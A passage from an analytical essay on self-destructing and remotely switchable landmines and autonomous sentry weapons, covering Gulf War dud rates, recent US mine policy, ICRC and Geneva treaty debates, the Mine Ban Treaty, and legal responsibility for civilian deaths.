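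Differences in terrain may explain part of the gap between the test results and the Gulf War results. The almost 67,000 test mines lay on a proving ground, while the Gulf War mines fell on desert, and according to service manuals, these mines become less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and vegetation. But later tests also found problems. An Army study in 2000 reported dud rates of over 7 per cent for one artillery-fired type with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones.

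The Kuwaiti figures are hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim, but they are consistent with the protocol, which allows 10 per cent to fail. They can't show whether the mines met the stricter limit of 1 in 1,000, because nobody established how many duds would still have exploded under a foot or a vehicle. The clearance workers treated every dud as dangerous. Some believed they had seen Gator duds explode without any apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. If they were right, a mine can still be dangerous after its battery has run down.

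A dud that will never explode still keeps people off the land, since a farmer can't tell it from a live mine. The US Army puts the average Gator minefield at 650 by 200 metres, or 13 hectares. If 98 per cent of its mines blow up on time, far fewer are left to hit, but someone still has to search all 13 hectares before anyone can safely plough them. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives worldwide totals for 2025 of 115,453 anti-personnel mines destroyed and about 163 square kilometres cleared. That is roughly 1,400 square metres per mine. The totals don't separate self-destructing mines from others, so they can't be used to tell whether timers have improved since the Gulf War.

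### The first days

A timer that never failed would still leave the weapon live until the set time. Suppose a weapon covers the whole road into the village and fires on everyone. The formula used earlier for the gun on the hill gives the chance that this weapon fires on at least one civilian before the timer shuts it down.

| Timer setting | One civilian enters every five days | Five civilians enter a day |
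|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3% | 57% |
| 48 hours | 33% | Over 99% |
| 15 days | 95% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A four-hour timer greatly reduces the risk to civilians on a road they seldom use, while a 30-day timer gives almost no protection to people who use the road during that month. A real minefield would usually be less dangerous than a gun because mines leave gaps that a gun doesn't. But in those first weeks, the length of the timer and the location of the weapon affect the risk much more than whether the mechanism fails once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

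Timers also run for a fixed period, whatever happens in the war. If a ceasefire begins on the second day, a 15-day mine may stay live for almost two more weeks. An army that still needs the mine after 15 days has to lay another. Keeping 1,000 of these mines in place for a year would mean laying them about 24 times. At the manual's failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, that would leave 480 to 1,200 unexploded mines in the field, and people nearby would be exposed to live mines for the whole year.

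Scattered mines can endanger people who are already in the area. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reported in March that four munitions experts had identified American anti-tank mines from the Gator system in photographs from a village outside Shiraz, in southern Iran. The United States is the only party to the war known to have that system. The village is about three miles from an Iranian missile site, and experts thought the mines might have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers.

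Witnesses told Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist visiting with Iranian government representatives, that a 31-year-old father was killed there. The state news agency reported at least one death. State television reported several, according to CBS News, and state media said some of the devices exploded when people handled them. The evidence for the type of mine is fairly strong, but the reports of deaths come through a government at war with the United States. The American command declined to comment.

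A large vehicle is supposed to set off these mines, but moving one by hand can also detonate it. The timer makes the field safer for a farmer next year, but it adds another danger because the mine destroys itself by exploding. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that a mine could detonate hours or days after landing, beside somebody who didn't know it was there.

### Fences, signs and patrols

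Under the protocol, an army may lay anti-personnel mines without timers if it keeps civilians out. It must mark the edge of the minefield, put up a fence or something equivalent, and have soldiers monitor the area. Before leaving, it must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. The fence can stop people who are new to the area, such as a returning family that has never heard of the minefield.

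The protocol requires signs to be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, to carry the word "mines" in a local language as well as an official one, and to stand close enough together that a civilian approaching from any side can see one. Armies must also prevent people from removing, defacing or hiding them. But signs fade and rust, and villagers short of building material may take the posts. Even intact signs don't protect a toddler who can't understand them or a farmer who has no other field to work.

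Patrols can make up for some of this. A soldier walking the fence can replace a missing sign, turn a child back, or notice that a footpath now runs through a gap. The protocol makes one exception that relies on such soldiers. A unit can go without the marking and fence for up to 72 hours around certain mines that throw fragments in one direction, if the mines are right beside the unit and soldiers keep civilians away. But patrols need soldiers, and armies often lay mines because they have too few soldiers.

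The duty to fence and monitor also lapses if enemy action forces an army out of the area. The rule is realistic, because a retreating army can't repair fences behind enemy lines. The protocol calls for the army that takes over to maintain the protection as far as it can. That army may not know where the mines are, though, and the boundary is most likely to become dangerous when the front moves across it.

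The Gulf War shows that minefield records can quickly fail, even in a winning army. The protocol had not yet been amended, but American doctrine already required troops to report and record minefields. According to an Army report quoted by the GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions "without reporting or recording the missions". During the ground offensive, units unknowingly drove through Gator minefields. According to another document, the locations and timer settings were "next to impossible to obtain and pass to ground component commanders".

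Many of these minefields were also unmarked because troops had no quick, simple way to mark them. One Army report blamed deaths on unmarked minefields and areas full of other duds. The services attributed none of their 81 landmine casualties to American mines, but in 46 of those cases nobody had identified the mine. Marines also found that blowing sand buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones. Water can also disturb mines, as seasonal rains do in the Kurdistan region of Iraq, and a map made when a mine was laid can't show where a flood later carried it.

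A decade later, the auditors found that many of the records had been lost or destroyed, or contradicted each other. The Army wasn't sure whether it had laid two minefields of unknown type. It had these problems even though it was well equipped and its own soldiers were at risk. Kuwaiti herders depended on the same records, but had no radio link to a headquarters that might have checked them.

### Weapons with an off-switch

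After the war, American officers proposed mines that they could turn on and off from a distance, so that their own troops could pass through. These differ from command-detonated mines, which a person sets off at a target and which the Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit (Human Rights Watch, 2020). Someone who switches on a minefield decides only when it is live. While it is on, its mines explode under anyone who steps on them, so it is still a guard weapon.

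A switch can deal with more kinds of change than a timer or a fence. An officer can turn off a minefield or a sentry gun when a ceasefire begins, when families come home, or when an ambulance needs to get through. The officer can also leave it off until an attack seems likely, which cuts the time between the decision to turn it on and the shot from months to perhaps minutes.

Someone who can switch a weapon off still has to learn that circumstances have changed and act on it. The man in Illinois who rigged a shotgun in his shed could have unloaded it on any of the days before it killed someone. People can also leave a weapon off when they need it. The automatic gun on USS Stark was on standby when missiles hit the ship.

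The off-switch also depends on a connection to the weapon. Shelling can destroy a control post, a battery can run down, and hills, weather or interference can block a radio signal. Designers have to decide beforehand whether the weapon will turn itself off when the signal stops (fail safe) or stay on (fail armed).

Making a weapon switch off when its control link breaks protects a family that walks up the road after the army has abandoned its control post. But it also leaves the soldiers behind the weapon unprotected whenever the link breaks, which is more likely during an attack than on a quiet day. An army whose radios worked 99 per cent of the time in peacetime tests therefore cannot assume that the weapon will be on for 99 per cent of attacks.

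A minefield that stays armed when its controls fail still protects the soldiers behind it, but once its control post is gone, it becomes an ordinary minefield that nobody can switch off. Staying armed is a poor choice for mines in particular, because they can outlast the post, the army and the war. It is easier to justify for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, because few civilians come within range at sea and one missed missile can kill dozens of sailors.

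Designers can also compromise by having the weapon stay armed for a set time after the last signal and then turn off. A four-hour limit gives soldiers four hours to restore the connection. On the road where one civilian enters every five days, the chance that someone walks into the live area in that time is 3 per cent, as shown in the table. On the busier road it is 57 per cent, so a busy road needs a much shorter limit.

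Switching off a minefield is harder than switching off a gun, because every mine has to respond. If 99 per cent of 1,000 mines turn off, 10 are still live in a field that the officer believes is safe. He may then open the gate, which he would never do if he knew the field was live. Switchable mines therefore still need to be fenced while they are off and cleared afterwards.

### American policy and its critics

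In 2020 the United States allowed its forces to use self-destructing anti-personnel mines anywhere. In 2022 President Biden limited their use to the Korean Peninsula, but late in 2024 his government sent Ukraine "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to both self-destruct and self-deactivate. This ended a 32-year pause on exports, according to an issue brief by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021, since updated).

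On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the Biden policy, the Daily Herald reported. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon is now called, published his memo and the attached interim rules, which apply until he signs a permanent policy. They remove all general geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Every mine must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a back-up. The armed services may also buy systems that they can switch on when a threat is imminent or probable and off when it subsides.

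Hegseth argues that mines let fewer soldiers delay attackers and steer them towards places where American fire can reach them. The interim rules describe mines that reliably self-destruct in time as an appropriate way to limit the risk to civilians. The rules are stricter than the protocol in some respects. For example, they require timers even in hand-laid mines behind a fence, where the protocol allows mines that last indefinitely. The Department of Defense made a similar comparison to defend its 2020 policy.

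The Pentagon has a good case that timers reduce long-term harm. Even if 5 per cent of self-destructing mines fail, laying 10,000 would leave about 500 in the ground, compared with thousands if none had a timer. FCNL calls the claim that some mines are "smart" or "non-persistent" false, and points out that the Gulf War mines failed about 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. That ratio is roughly right, but it measures the Pentagon's error rather than the share of mines that failed. If the services' own count of the mines is correct, most of them probably did destroy themselves.

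The military benefit is harder to establish. The GAO received no evidence that the 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War had killed any Iraqi soldiers, damaged their equipment or slowed them down. Some effects would leave little trace, since American records wouldn't show a driver avoiding a road because of mines. Still, an army needs evidence of a benefit to justify exposing civilians to mines.

Amnesty International USA objects that the new policy puts more civilians at risk and erodes the prohibition on anti-personnel mines. The second objection would hold even if every American timer worked, because other governments might feel freer to lay mines without timers. Removing the geographic limits also makes safety depend more on where each commander chooses to lay mines, and a timer can't correct a badly chosen location.

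The interim rules, like the protocol, require effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. In April 2026, a month after Hegseth's deadline for a proposed permanent policy, Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch wrote to ask him what the current policy was. In the letter, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), she also asked whether American forces had used Gator mines in Iran and, if so, whether they had warned civilians before or afterwards. If the mines near Shiraz were meant to block missile launchers, a warning would not necessarily have defeated their purpose, because a driver who knows that a road is mined still has to stop or take another route.

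## What must the people who switch on such a weapon foresee, and who answers for a death?

An officer who sets a 15-day timer or fences off a road is predicting what will happen there after he leaves. Three main rules of the laws of war apply when he attacks. Distinction allows him to aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or at fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to keep fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires him to do everything feasible to check his target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, warn them where he can, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

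A rifleman can apply these rules just before he fires, but the officer who sets the invented gun on the hill has to apply them when he switches it on, perhaps three weeks before it shoots anybody. He can't check a target who hasn't arrived. He also has to weigh an unknown number of civilian deaths against a military advantage that may be gone by the time the gun fires. Killing a scout after a ceasefire, for example, gains his army nothing.

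### When does the attack begin?

The ICRC's position paper bases its case for new law on this delay. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether an attack with such a weapon begins when a soldier activates it or only when somebody sets it off. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because human beings must make the legal judgements and have no further part in choosing the target after that. Its other reason is that the 1996 mine protocol already applies several of the rules on attacks to the laying of a mine.

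The first of these reasons works backwards from the result the ICRC needs. The 1977 treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a gun that has not fired has done no violence yet. Dating the attack from when the weapon is set also means, oddly, that if a mine laid in Bosnia in 1993 kills a woman of twenty this year, the attack on her began more than ten years before she was born.

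But dating the attack from the moment she stepped on the mine creates a worse problem, because the soldier who laid it would then have had no duties towards her at the only time he could have fulfilled them. It is therefore more workable to date the attack from activation, especially for weapons that nobody watches.

The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) objects that a user can't complete the required legal assessment at activation. He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing that this particular person or object is that target. Because the duty concerns the actual target, it continues until someone or something has identified that target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* illustrates the point with mobile rocket launchers. An officer may decide in advance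 that all of them are lawful targets and still not know that the object a sensor has found is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

The two views are compatible if the attack begins at activation and continues until the shot. An officer with a camera on the gun would then have to keep watching. With a mine he can't watch, so he might argue that checking wasn't feasible. The ICRC rejects that excuse where another weapon would have let him check. If he had a spare soldier who could have watched the road, it is no defence that a mine can't identify who is coming. This could rule out many guard weapons, because armies often use them to need fewer soldiers on watch. An army with nobody to spare could still argue that posting a soldier wasn't feasible.

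### From foresight to a ban

If the attack begins at activation, the user has to judge every strike the weapon might make before the first one. According to the ICRC, the user must consider anyone or anything that might set it off, anywhere in the area, for as long as it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. In the invented village, the families' return is easy to foresee, because the army moved them out and their animals are still there. The user can also foresee a ceasefire, but not its date. It is harder to say whether a lost driver from another district is foreseeable.

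The ICRC is less clear about how certain the officer must be. In places it asks him to "ensure" that every possible strike will be lawful, which nobody could do with a gun that fires on everyone. Elsewhere it asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the weapon's effects. On the quieter road in the timer example, the risk of firing on a civilian was 3 per cent over four hours and 33 per cent over 48 hours. Many officers might accept a 3 per cent risk and few should accept 33 per cent, but the ICRC doesn't set a limit between the two.

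An army's lawyer might also argue that the officer directed the gun at scouts, so the villager's death was incidental, like that of a civilian standing near a bombed bridge. The law tolerates such deaths if they aren't excessive. This argument has some force when civilians rarely match the target profile, but very little when the gun fires on everyone, because the officer has then aimed it at villagers as much as at scouts. In a similar example from the ICRC, someone who activates a weapon against troop carriers carries out an indiscriminate attack if he could expect civilian vehicles to set it off, or if he doesn't know what else might.

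The ICRC next argues that a user can judge strikes in advance only if the legal status of the targets is likely to stay the same. Tanks, warships and military radars, which it calls "military objectives by nature", pass this test, but a hotel that houses troops for a while does not. This is a sound reason to prefer tanks to hotels as targets, but the weapon may still hit something else, as when an anti-vehicle mine meant for tanks blows up a tractor.

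Whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds, and sensors are poor at detecting a surrender or a wound. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The organization finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, but this wording leaves room for exceptions. Existing law might permit a gun that covers a sealed tunnel with no civilians for miles around, for example, though even that gun could unlawfully shoot an enemy soldier who was trying to surrender.

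The ICRC argues that a ban can be justified even if some uses would be lawful. States have often banned weapons that armies could sometimes use lawfully, because the overall harm outweighed the military benefit. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC adds that people may acquire, modify or misuse such weapons, including for crime and terrorism (ICRC). The case for the proposed ban rests partly on a forecast of how armies and others will behave, and the history of mines is good evidence for that forecast.

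The claim that the ban would match present practice is weaker, because armies still use some autonomous weapons against people. Both sides in Myanmar are still laying anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC itself counts as autonomous weapons. The claim is broadly true of computerised guns, which armies use against objects and not people.

The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects a user can't adequately understand, predict and explain. It expects this ban to cover many systems that use machine learning, especially if they can change their behaviour after activation. The same test should rule out a pressure mine on a village path, because a user can predict how the mine works but often not who will step on it. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on targets, time, area and the number of strikes. It would allow them only where there are no civilians, and would require a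 supervisor who can switch them off or, where that isn't feasible, a mechanism that destroys or disables them.

The condition about civilians is the most likely to fail in a place like the village, which was empty when the officer switched on the gun. It protects the families only if someone keeps checking that it still holds or the weapon shuts down before they can return.

### What the Geneva draft would limit

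Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that also includes the mine protocol. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects can't be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It then lists practical measures that states "should" take:

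- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, or otherwise restrict the scale of the operation
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians.

The effects of limiting time and area multiply. If people enter evenly across the area and through the month, a weapon that covers a quarter of the ground for a tenth of the time will have a fortieth as many of them come within its reach. On the road that five civilians use each day, that cuts the expected number in 30 days from 150 to just under four. A gun that fires on everyone would still probably kill somebody.

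A cap on engagements limits how many people a weapon can fire on before someone resets it. If only one in a hundred people who enter the area is hostile, a gun limited to one person still has a 99 per cent chance of shooting a civilian. The cap protects the next civilian, provided that whoever resets the gun first checks whom it hit.

The draft contains no figures, so each state would decide how long is too long. It also doesn't require anyone to mark or fence the perimeter or warn the people who live nearby, although the mine protocol requires this for many minefields. A line on a headquarters map would count as "defined", even though people on the ground might not know where it was, as happened along the yellow line in Gaza.

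A perimeter protects people outside it by keeping the weapon from firing at them. It also gives the army a smaller area to search and watch. It does nothing for a child who walks in, and she is in more danger if the army treats crossing the line as proof of hostility. The words "military objects" in the same clause would have protected her better, because a weapon restricted to tanks and radars would not be allowed to fire at a child on foot.

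The ICRC complained that this restriction had been dropped from the July 2026 draft and asked for its return. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that the group had deleted important paragraphs after a few delegations demanded last-minute changes. Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. The December draft had listed its limits on time, area and perimeter as such measures, but neither country said which measures had been removed.

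The new text still covers guard weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the talks that the definition excludes a weapon if soldiers have themselves picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, but includes a system that selects its own targets within a category. The gun on the hill is covered because "anyone who comes up the road" is a category.

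### A treaty, or the law as it stands?

The speeches at that preparatory meeting appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria, South Africa and Panama wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussion. Switzerland also wanted a binding treaty but would accept one combined with non-binding rules.

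Russia said that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The United States, less directly, asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with voluntary exchanges about what states already do. India also supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

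The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics often allow. If the law forbids indiscriminate attacks, an officer who leaves the gun on after the villagers return may already be breaking it, and a new treaty wouldn't make him more attentive. Detailed rules may also go out of date. But states disagree about what existing law requires, including when an attack begins. Türkiye joined the September consensus but stated that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards. It also said that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Two states could therefore endorse the same text while their armies set identical guns under different rules.

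Most countries favour a treaty. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules, including many outside the convention. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a figure of 98 during the review conference in November. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), but voting for such a resolution is a much weaker commitment than signing a treaty.

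But the conference decides by consensus, so a few opponents can stop the rest. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year earlier.

On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to move from discussing the problem to developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

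A majority of the parties could start negotiations on a new protocol without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots, any state may propose them in writing, and a conference must follow if 65 or more of the parties agree. Russia and South Africa warned against taking the subject outside the convention. A treaty without the main military powers would not restrict their weapons, though it might still influence what other armies buy.

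### The Mine Ban Treaty as a precedent

States have had a similar argument about mines. In 1907 they agreed that certain automatic sea mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. They restricted landmines in a 1980 convention and tightened those restrictions in 1996. Most governments soon decided that fences and timers weren't enough for mines aimed at people and negotiated a ban outside the convention.

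The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time for clearance. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its trigger, as a mine designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC uses the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Neither ban requires proof that a given mine or gun would hit a civilian.

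The treaty has 162 members, but Russia, the United States and China never joined. The ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in victims, although changes in wars and in record-keeping make its exact effect hard to measure. The ICRC also admits that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their likely enemies do.

The same reluctance has now led five members to leave. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Poland and the Baltic states argued that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland also cited the long-term threat from Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine. These reasons are serious, since Russia borders all five countries and never accepted the ban.

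They also had a practical reason to leave in peacetime. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the country is then at war, it remains bound until the fighting ends. The rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most want the weapon. It also encourages a government that fears war to leave early, before it knows whether it will need mines.

The ICRC concludes from such history that bans work best before armies come to depend on a weapon. Its best example is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, adopted before anyone had used them in battle. Armies came to depend on mines long ago. Sentry guns are already on sale, but few countries rely on them to shoot people automatically, so they could still be banned early.

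### Who answers for a dead child?

Suppose a captain orders the gun on the hill into automatic mode, and a corporal switches it on. Three weeks after the order, the gun kills a nine-year-old girl whose family has just come home. Nobody is at the screen, and the gun works as its makers intended.

The captain chose the place and the rule, so he is the obvious person to answer for the deaths. If a patrol had told him about the returning families and he left the gun on, he may have knowingly carried out an indiscriminate attack, which can be a war crime. If the patrol's report reached headquarters but not him, he may only have been careless. War-crimes law generally punishes intention and, in some courts, recklessness, so carelessness is usually a matter for military discipline. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent his subordinates' crimes, but this doesn't apply to the gun, because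 it is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

The corporal has a good defence. When he turned the gun on, only scouts used the road, and the order was not obviously illegal. He would be in a different position if he had been on watch with the power to stop the gun. If he had recognised the girl, had time to act and let the gun fire, he would have been the person best placed to save her.

The manufacturer can argue that it supplied what the army ordered, a gun that fires on people. That defence fails if the company claimed the gun could recognise children or hid a known fault. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) largely protects military suppliers from lawsuits over a design if they followed precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

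The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. If the shot broke the laws of war, the state may owe compensation. But if its lawyers classify the death as lawful incidental harm, it owes the family nothing under those rules. Even relatives with a strong claim may find no court willing to hear a case against a foreign army. The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations, so the army's own side would judge what had happened.

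Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that truly autonomous weapons leave nobody we could fairly blame for a death. The programmers can't predict what a learning machine will do, the commander can't control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. It would be unjust to blame the programmers or the commander anyway, but we owe it to the dead to hold someone responsible.

The standard reply is that a machine never decides to attack. According to the ICRC, a human always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. The December draft likewise stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, a statement that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. This reply is convincing for the gun on the hill, because the captain knew it would fire on anyone who came. Judges reasoned in much the same way about people who set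 spring guns.

Sparrow's argument applies better to a weapon whose behaviour its user couldn't have predicted. Even then, someone chose to switch on a weapon they didn't understand, and they can answer for that choice. That person is harder to identify when the weapon is part of a network. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, describes systems in which the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next.

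For simple guard weapons, the remaining problem is mostly one of proof and punishment. Everyone may agree that the captain was responsible for the gun even when no court can show that he knew enough to be guilty of a crime. The same problem arises when a human soldier shoots the wrong person by honest mistake. Guard weapons make it worse because the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who can act on it. The patrol knew about the families, but the captain controlled the gun, and by the third week he might have gone home and left it to a successor.

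Armies could narrow this gap by naming one officer for each active weapon and recording every handover. That officer would have a duty to find out who was using the area and to switch the gun off if villagers came back. A successor who signed for the gun on the hill could no longer say that the decision had been somebody else's. English law already holds people responsible if they knowingly take over a spring gun that has been set.

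Courts have punished senior officials over weapons that fired by themselves. In 1993 a Berlin court convicted Heinz Kessler, East Germany's former defence minister, and his deputy Fritz Streletz over deaths at the border, including those of the men hit by SM-70s. Germany's highest criminal court later held that they had killed through a system they controlled, although neither had been near the fence. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). That case was easier than the girl's in one respect, because East Germany's leaders had meant the devices to hit people trying to leave.

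### Police and border guards in peacetime

The men who ran the border between the two Germanies could not rely on a soldier's right to shoot enemies, because there was no armed conflict there. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of force. According to the ICRC's summary, officials may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the threat. The United Nations' 1990 principles on police firearms allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and normally require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning first.

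A gun that fires on anyone who crosses a fence can't meet this standard, even if it reliably tells adults from children. A smuggler, a migrant and a herder looking for his goat may all have crossed illegally, but crossing alone doesn't threaten anybody's life. Even a gunman may put down his weapon before anyone needs to shoot. A police officer has to judge the danger at the moment he fires, and sensors that detect weight, heat or position can't measure that danger. The ICRC thinks that using autonomous weapons against people in this way would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

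Armed forces also do police work during wars, for example when they deal with civilians at a checkpoint or a crowd in an occupied town. The stricter rules for police work can then apply a few streets from the fighting, and whoever activates a gun has to know which rules apply to each person it may shoot. The Mine Ban Treaty avoids this difficulty because it applies in both peace and war. The Geneva talks are held under a convention that covers only armed conflict, so rules drafted there by 2028 could leave an automatic gun on a peacetime border governed by human rights law alone.
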